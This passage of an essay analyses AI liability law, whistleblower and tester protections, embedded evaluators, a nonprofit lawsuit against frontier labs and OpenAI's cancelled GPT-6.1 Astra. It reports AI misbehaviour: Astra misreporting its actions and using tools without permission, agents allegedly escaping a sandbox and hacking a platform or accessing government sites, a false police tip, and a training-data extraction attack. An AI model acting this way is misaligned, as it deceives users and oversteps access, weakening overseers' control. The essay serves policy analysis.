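#### Polluters that report themselves

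Under the EPA's audit policy, a company that finds its own violation can avoid most or all of the punitive part of its fine. It must normally report the violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60. The policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm, and the agency can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the law.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. So leniency seems to work best on companies that already fear getting caught. In an earlier study, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that companies mostly disclosed minor violations, such as paperwork failures. A similar policy for AI might produce many reports of missed deadlines and few of dangerous models.

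### Protection for outside testers

People outside a company can find dangers it would prefer not to investigate. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a system for handling their reports. Testers would use a standard form to identify the system, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. Developers would accept reports about many kinds of harm, not only conventional security faults, and promise not to take legal action against testers who follow agreed rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company it might concern, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

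Such a system makes a warning more likely to reach the company and harder to dispute, since a dated report in a standard form leaves little doubt about what the company learned. That may be why a cautious lawyer would object to it. Developers would also receive large numbers of poor reports, as Oracle and the sites that get copyright notices do.

A case from 2023 shows that the approach can work without a special law. Researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reveal text from its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing, which gave the company time to respond and a deadline for doing so.

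US law only partly protects testers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But private companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot encourages delusions. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI. It thought researchers' main obstacles were outside copyright law, and included companies' control of their own platforms. A law that only blocked hostile lawsuits would therefore help less than one that also stopped developers from closing testers' accounts in retaliation, as Midjourney allegedly did to Reid Southen.

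### Protection for employees

Employees often see a danger first, but may lose their jobs for reporting it. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes how Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its agreement not to criticise the company, risking shares worth nearly $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. He and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published a letter calling for anonymous reporting channels and an end to such agreements.

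Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and releasing a dangerous model may break no law. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law protects reports to a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but not disclosures to the press. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell officers and directors about the reports at least quarterly.

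The duty to inform officers and directors could help plaintiffs who seek punitive damages in California, because a quarterly briefing makes it hard for senior people to deny having heard of a reported danger. But an engineer who discovered the shopping agent's fault would probably get no protection from SB 53, because the fault is not a catastrophic risk.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. According to AIWI, it would ban retaliation against employees who report AI risks in good faith, make restrictive secrecy agreements unenforceable and let employees sue in federal court, where they could win double back pay. AIWI lists the bill as still before Congress. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

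Company policies can promise protection where the law does not. OpenAI published its policy in 2024, but AIWI concluded in a preliminary evaluation that it gives no assurance that the company won't use attorney–client privilege to keep investigations of employees' concerns out of court. So an employee could be safe from dismissal while the outcome of the investigation stayed secret.

### Evaluators inside the companies

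In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, announcing agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research will look for signs that models subvert their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. The source for Anthropic's terms is a report by Dmytro Syzov (2026) for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, and the source for Apollo Research's publication terms is Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*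 (2026).

| Evaluator and host | Access | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Its own assessments. Anthropic has no veto, but can remove information in categories set in advance, including customer data, model architecture and legally privileged material |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI attests to the information or it can establish the finding independently |
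| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a few models and selected internal tests | One report, after OpenAI has requested any redactions. It can't include results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

All three evaluators may tell readers when restrictions have affected their conclusions. METR has already done so in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosing that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

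Liam Byrne, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing information could help other AI developers, but accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, requesting a confidential copy by 11 December.

Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to social ties between METR's staff and AI companies, and argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that evaluators in general have a strong reason not to upset developers, because they need the developers' voluntary cooperation. Apollo Research itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding may achieve little if the findings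 have little influence on a developer's decisions.

The arrangement may soon spread. According to Anthropic, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. But a company can abandon a voluntary pledge, and the incentive to do so is strongest for companies that benefit most from not knowing about risks.

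#### Whether their reports would count as notice

No court appears to have ruled on whether reports from embedded evaluators count as notice, but ordinary legal principles suggest that they usually would. An evaluator's knowledge may not count as the developer's, but once she tells an engineer or manager what she has found, that person's knowledge normally does. Courts often admit an outsider's report to show that a company received a warning, even when they would not admit it to prove that the warning was correct.

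A report's content matters too. METR's report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research does not identify a specific fault that could injure someone. A finding that a particular model deceives its users when a task fails would be much closer to the tester's email.

A report can give notice even if some of its findings can't be published. Transluce will send the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board its complete findings, including results about internal models that it can't publish. If the committee read about a serious danger and OpenAI did nothing, plaintiffs would have strong evidence that people at the top knew about it. But the plaintiffs might still have to show that the foundation's directors count as decision-makers for the OpenAI company they were suing.

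Plaintiffs could seek the full report in discovery, and a judge could protect trade secrets by limiting who sees it. Privilege would be a greater obstacle. It should not cover an ordinary safety assessment, but a developer could try to shield the next one by having its lawyers commission it, as companies do after data breaches. Plaintiffs also have to know what to ask for, and the public version may not reveal a danger in an unreleased model. If evaluators had to publish the date and general subject of every serious warning, without the technical details, victims would know that a record exists.

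## Warnings about dangers that have not yet caused harm

Suppose the tester who examined the shopping agent later tests an unreleased model from the same developer. The model breaks into a copy of a hospital's computer network in 6 of 20 attempts. Her report identifies the model and the behaviour, as her email about the agent did. But nobody can claim damages, because nobody has used the model to attack a real hospital. The developer can also dispute whether anyone ever will.

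For the shopping agent, the developer could multiply a failure rate by the number of users. The hospital test requires a longer chain of guesses:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals who try to use the model against a hospital each year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share who get past the model's safeguards | 1% | 20% |
| Share of those whose attack works on a real hospital | 5% | 30% |
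| Share of those who could not have done it without this model | 10% | 50% |
| Extra successful attacks a year | 0.0005 | 30 |

These figures are invented, but none is absurd on its own. Together, the low estimates imply one extra attack every 2,000 years, and the high ones imply one about every 12 days. A manager who wants to release the model on schedule could probably find an honest expert who supports the low estimates.

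Acting on the warning also means giving up more. The shopping agent needed a payment block, but the safest response to the hospital test may be to delay or withhold the model. The developer would then lose revenue to competitors, and hospitals would lose a tool that could find weaknesses in their own networks.

### Risk without injury

A plaintiff normally can't win damages for negligence unless she has suffered harm. Federal courts apply a similar limit to other claims. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed only the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses to seek damages over those alerts, because the rest had faced a risk of harm that never came about.

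Some states make an exception for people exposed to a toxic substance, who can recover the cost of medical check-ups before they fall ill. A hospital might similarly try to claim the cost of strengthening its network after the developer released the model. But thousands of other hospitals would have the same claim, and courts often reject claims for purely financial loss.

Until someone is hurt, the developer faces only a possible future cost from the tester's report. A court can act earlier by issuing an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The justices in *TransUnion* accepted that a serious and imminent risk can justify an injunction.

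### Vague warnings and the duty of care

A warning can matter in a negligence case even if it doesn't identify a victim. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which followed the death of a Florida man in the 2001 anthrax attacks. The Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory that keeps anthrax has a duty to guard it against theft and criminal misuse, even though nobody could know whom a thief would kill. The danger was severe, and better security was an obvious precaution.

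But foreseeable danger does not always create a legal duty. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman caught COVID-19 from her husband, who had allegedly caught it at work. The California Supreme Court accepted that such infections were foreseeable, but ruled that employers had no duty to prevent them because the burden on businesses, courts and the community would be too great. Ramakrishnan thinks judges may need to dismiss many claims over AI capabilities for similar reasons, since a model that can find weaknesses in software also helps people repair them. He does not think developers should be immune.

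A statement that AI could destroy civilisation is much less useful to a court than the hospital test. The statement identifies no model, failure or precaution short of stopping development, so a jury would struggle to decide what a careful developer should have done differently. After the hospital test, a careful developer could improve the model's safeguards, offer it only to security firms at first, or delay its release.

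### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

Four nonprofits are nevertheless trying to use general warnings in court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026).

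The nonprofits want an injunction, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). It would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had on the day of the complaint. It would also bar them from letting AI systems, by themselves, conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

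- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- using or releasing advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- using or releasing AI that breaks into other people's computers
- using or releasing AI that its developer might lose control of

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains this as harm to public health and enjoyment.

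This law is well suited to a danger that has not yet caused a catastrophe, because the plaintiffs are not asking for damages. They still have to show that they lost money or property. Irreplaceable says it diverted resources from other work to deal with AI risks. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that this kind of spending can be enough, as long as the money did not go towards the lawsuit itself.

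Much of the evidence comes from the companies' leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, and Elon Musk, who warned of "civilization destruction".

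These statements resemble the surveys in which YouTube's employees estimated how much of the site was copyrighted. The statements show that the companies' leaders took the danger seriously, but not that any of them knew of a fault in a particular model. The recent incidents the plaintiffs cite are more specific. They allege that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly protected environment and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not find out until days later.

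Even if the plaintiffs prove all this, a judge may hesitate to decide whether an entire industry should stop. The proposed order would also be hard to apply. It limits a model's capability rather than its danger, so it would block a new model that was both more capable and safer than the old one.

As of 13 November, no defendant had responded to the complaint in court and no judge had ruled on it, according to Bot Mutiny. States have asked for narrower orders. Claims Journal reports that Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

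### The cost of speaking openly

Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google are being sued for continuing to build more powerful models, and a company lawyer who read that complaint could reasonably tell executives to stop estimating the chance of disaster in interviews. Another lawsuit against the same companies would support that advice. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users in Florida and California accuse the companies of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down.

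Companies would still disclose some risks, because the law requires a company that sells shares to disclose its main risks, and investors could sue if it left one out. The nonprofits also cite Anthropic's share registration documents, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Executives also have reasons to keep warning the public about AI risks. Their warnings attract attention, help to recruit safety researchers and give them influence over new laws. Altman and Musk have made such warnings for more than a decade. If the warnings became vaguer, the public would lose some information, but regulators learn little about any particular model from a chief executive's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

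It would be worse if companies published fewer incident reports and test results. The nonprofits also cite the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic itself reported to the police. A company whose disclosures are quoted against it may disclose less in future, unless the law requires disclosure. If the judge rejected the claims based on general remarks and let those based on specific incidents continue, executives could speak more freely, but companies would have more reason to hide incidents.

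### Tracing an attack to a model

Suppose the developer releases the model despite the hospital test, and a year later a criminal shuts down a real hospital's network. The hospital now has an injury to sue over, but it must still prove that the criminal used this model and that the developer's carelessness made a difference.

If the developer hosts the model, its logs may contain the criminal's requests, but an open release leaves no such record. The criminal may also have modified the model or combined it with others.

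Courts have occasionally helped plaintiffs who couldn't identify the maker of a harmful product. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued over DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, which was linked to cancer in daughters. Many companies had made DES, and decades later the women couldn't tell whose tablets had caused their illness. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market.

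Market shares would be a poor guide to how much harm each AI model had caused. The makers of DES sold essentially the same drug, but AI models differ greatly in their abilities and safeguards. A model with 2 per cent of downloads might be used in most attacks on hospitals if it was the only one that readily helped with them.

The hospital would also have to show that the carelessness caused the attack. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that this requirement is a serious weakness of negligence law. A plaintiff who shows that a developer should have tested its model more must also show that the extra tests would have changed the outcome. Ramakrishnan replies that courts are lenient about this proof when carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman became fatally ill after doctors at a naval hospital prescribed too high a dose of a drug. The appeals court held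 that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it.

The tester's report would make this part of the case easier for the hospital. The hospital would not have to guess what more testing might have found, because the developer had the result before release. But the hospital could not use the report to show which model the criminal used.

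Some contributions to a disaster are too indirect to support a lawsuit. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes its model and so helps competitors catch up with the leading developers. One of the leaders might then rush out a carelessly made product that hurts people. The victims could sue that developer, but not the company whose release had increased the competitive pressure.

### Losses larger than the company

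Ramakrishnan uses an example to show why liability has little effect on the largest risks. A developer can release a powerful model with more care or with less. Either release has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but the damage would be $1 trillion with more care and $5 trillion with less. The less careful release is more profitable, and the developer has less than $1 trillion in assets. The table assumes that the developer has $500 billion and would have to pay for any catastrophe.

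| Release | Damage in a catastrophe | Average harm to others | Average loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More careful | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Less careful | $5 trillion | $50 billion | $5 billion |

The developer loses everything in either catastrophe, so under strict liability it has no financial reason to prefer the smaller one. If the less careful release earned an extra $1 billion, the developer would choose it, even though that would add $40 billion to the average harm.

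Under a negligence rule, the developer might persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care if it chose the more careful release. On these figures, each 10-percentage-point increase in its chance of escaping liability would be worth $500 million. The more careful release would therefore have to raise that chance by more than 20 points to outweigh $1 billion in profit.

A warning about the danger of $5 trillion in harm would help only by making a jury more likely to blame the developer for ignoring it. Punitive damages would add nothing, because the company couldn't pay even the $5 trillion in compensation.

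Liability can even make a developer take more risk, in what Ramakrishnan calls a "gamble for resurrection". Suppose a company has $20 billion and expects a judgment of $30 billion for a harm it has already caused. Without new income, its owners will be left with nothing. If it rushes out a dangerous model that has a 30 per cent chance of earning $40 billion, they have the same chance of keeping $30 billion after the judgment is paid. A warning about the new model would hardly deter them, since they expect to lose everything anyway.

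Negligence liability reduces this temptation somewhat, because the company might win the first case and a reckless release could turn the jury against it. But Ramakrishnan worries that developers are already racing to build superhuman AI, and that one in financial trouble might race even faster.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results led OpenAI to cancel the planned October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra before the model had hurt any customer. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help.

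*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's explanation in its title. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

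Zeff called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. But the delay was short, as OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The only motive OpenAI has given is its own safety policy. Its researchers raised concerns, and the company judged that the model was not reliable enough. The results fit that explanation, but they don't show why OpenAI acted on these concerns after overriding its testers' doubts about GPT-4o in April 2025.

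Fear of liability is one possible reason OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Florida was already suing the company and had asked for outside oversight of its new models. OpenAI also had written evidence that the model deceived users and exceeded its instructions. If it had released the model and an agent had then emptied someone's bank account, a plaintiff could have used that evidence as very strong proof of conscious disregard. But no public document shows that lawyers influenced the decision.

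Political concerns were at least as pressing. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, and Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. Releasing a model that was worse at staying within its instructions would have been embarrassing.

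OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Businesses do not want an agent that lies about its work or uses services they have not approved. Waiting also did relatively little harm to OpenAI's business, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. A company without new products to sell might have interpreted the same test results differently.

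Safety policy and political pressure seem the most likely explanations, and liability may have added to both. Internal records could help distinguish them. If OpenAI set its pass mark before seeing the results, that would support its account. If managers lowered the mark for earlier models but not for this one, outside pressure would be a better explanation.

### Liability or rules set in advance

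Weil thinks liability should be the main way to reduce AI risk, because developers understand their models better than any regulator does. He doubts that a regulator could write rules that make frontier AI safe, short of a global ban on models above a certain capability. A developer that must pay for any harm has a reason to use everything it knows to prevent it, and to withhold a model when the best available precautions are not good enough. He also warns against detailed rules, which he says almost entirely stifled nuclear power in the US.

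Weil's plan to attach punitive damages to near misses works only if near misses are common. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, an award of $1 billion for each would cover the risk. With only 10, each award would have to be $100 billion, which could bankrupt the developer. He accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

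Near misses now seem fairly common. The nonprofits cite reports that AI companies were investigating thousands of unauthorised cyberattacks and similar events. These incidents give Weil's case only limited support, because many did little or no harm that anyone could sue over. For example, a false police tip that ends up in a spam folder may reveal a dangerous tendency, but it causes no injury for which a court could award punitive damages.

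Ramakrishnan now favours rules set in advance. The possibilities he describes range from compulsory disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants. He cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff as taking a broadly similar view in their forthcoming article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

Other critics of relying on liability raise different problems. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in unintended ways, and that state governments may lack the skills to do better. It calls for clear federal rules, but warns that too much focus on procedure can lead to "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of improving safety. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee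 that liability was useful but would not remove the incentive to race towards superintelligence, according to openparliament.ca.

The case for advance rules is stronger for a danger like the one in the hospital test. A regulator could act before anyone is injured, and would not have to trace an attack or collect $1 trillion afterwards. It could require an independent retest and forbid release until the model passed. Liability already gives the developer a reasonable incentive to fix the shopping agent's fault, which causes frequent, traceable harm that the developer can afford to pay for.

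The regulator would still have to decide what counts as passing. With 6 successes in 20 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's success rate runs from about 12 to 54 per cent. A copy of one hospital's network may also be easier or harder to attack than other networks. The regulator could block useful models by setting the limit too strictly or approve dangerous ones by setting it too loosely.

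Advance rules could also strengthen later lawsuits. Many US courts treat the violation of a safety law as negligence in itself, or at least as evidence of it. If a developer released the model after it failed a compulsory test, the hospital could prove negligence much more easily, though it would still have to show that the criminal had used that model.
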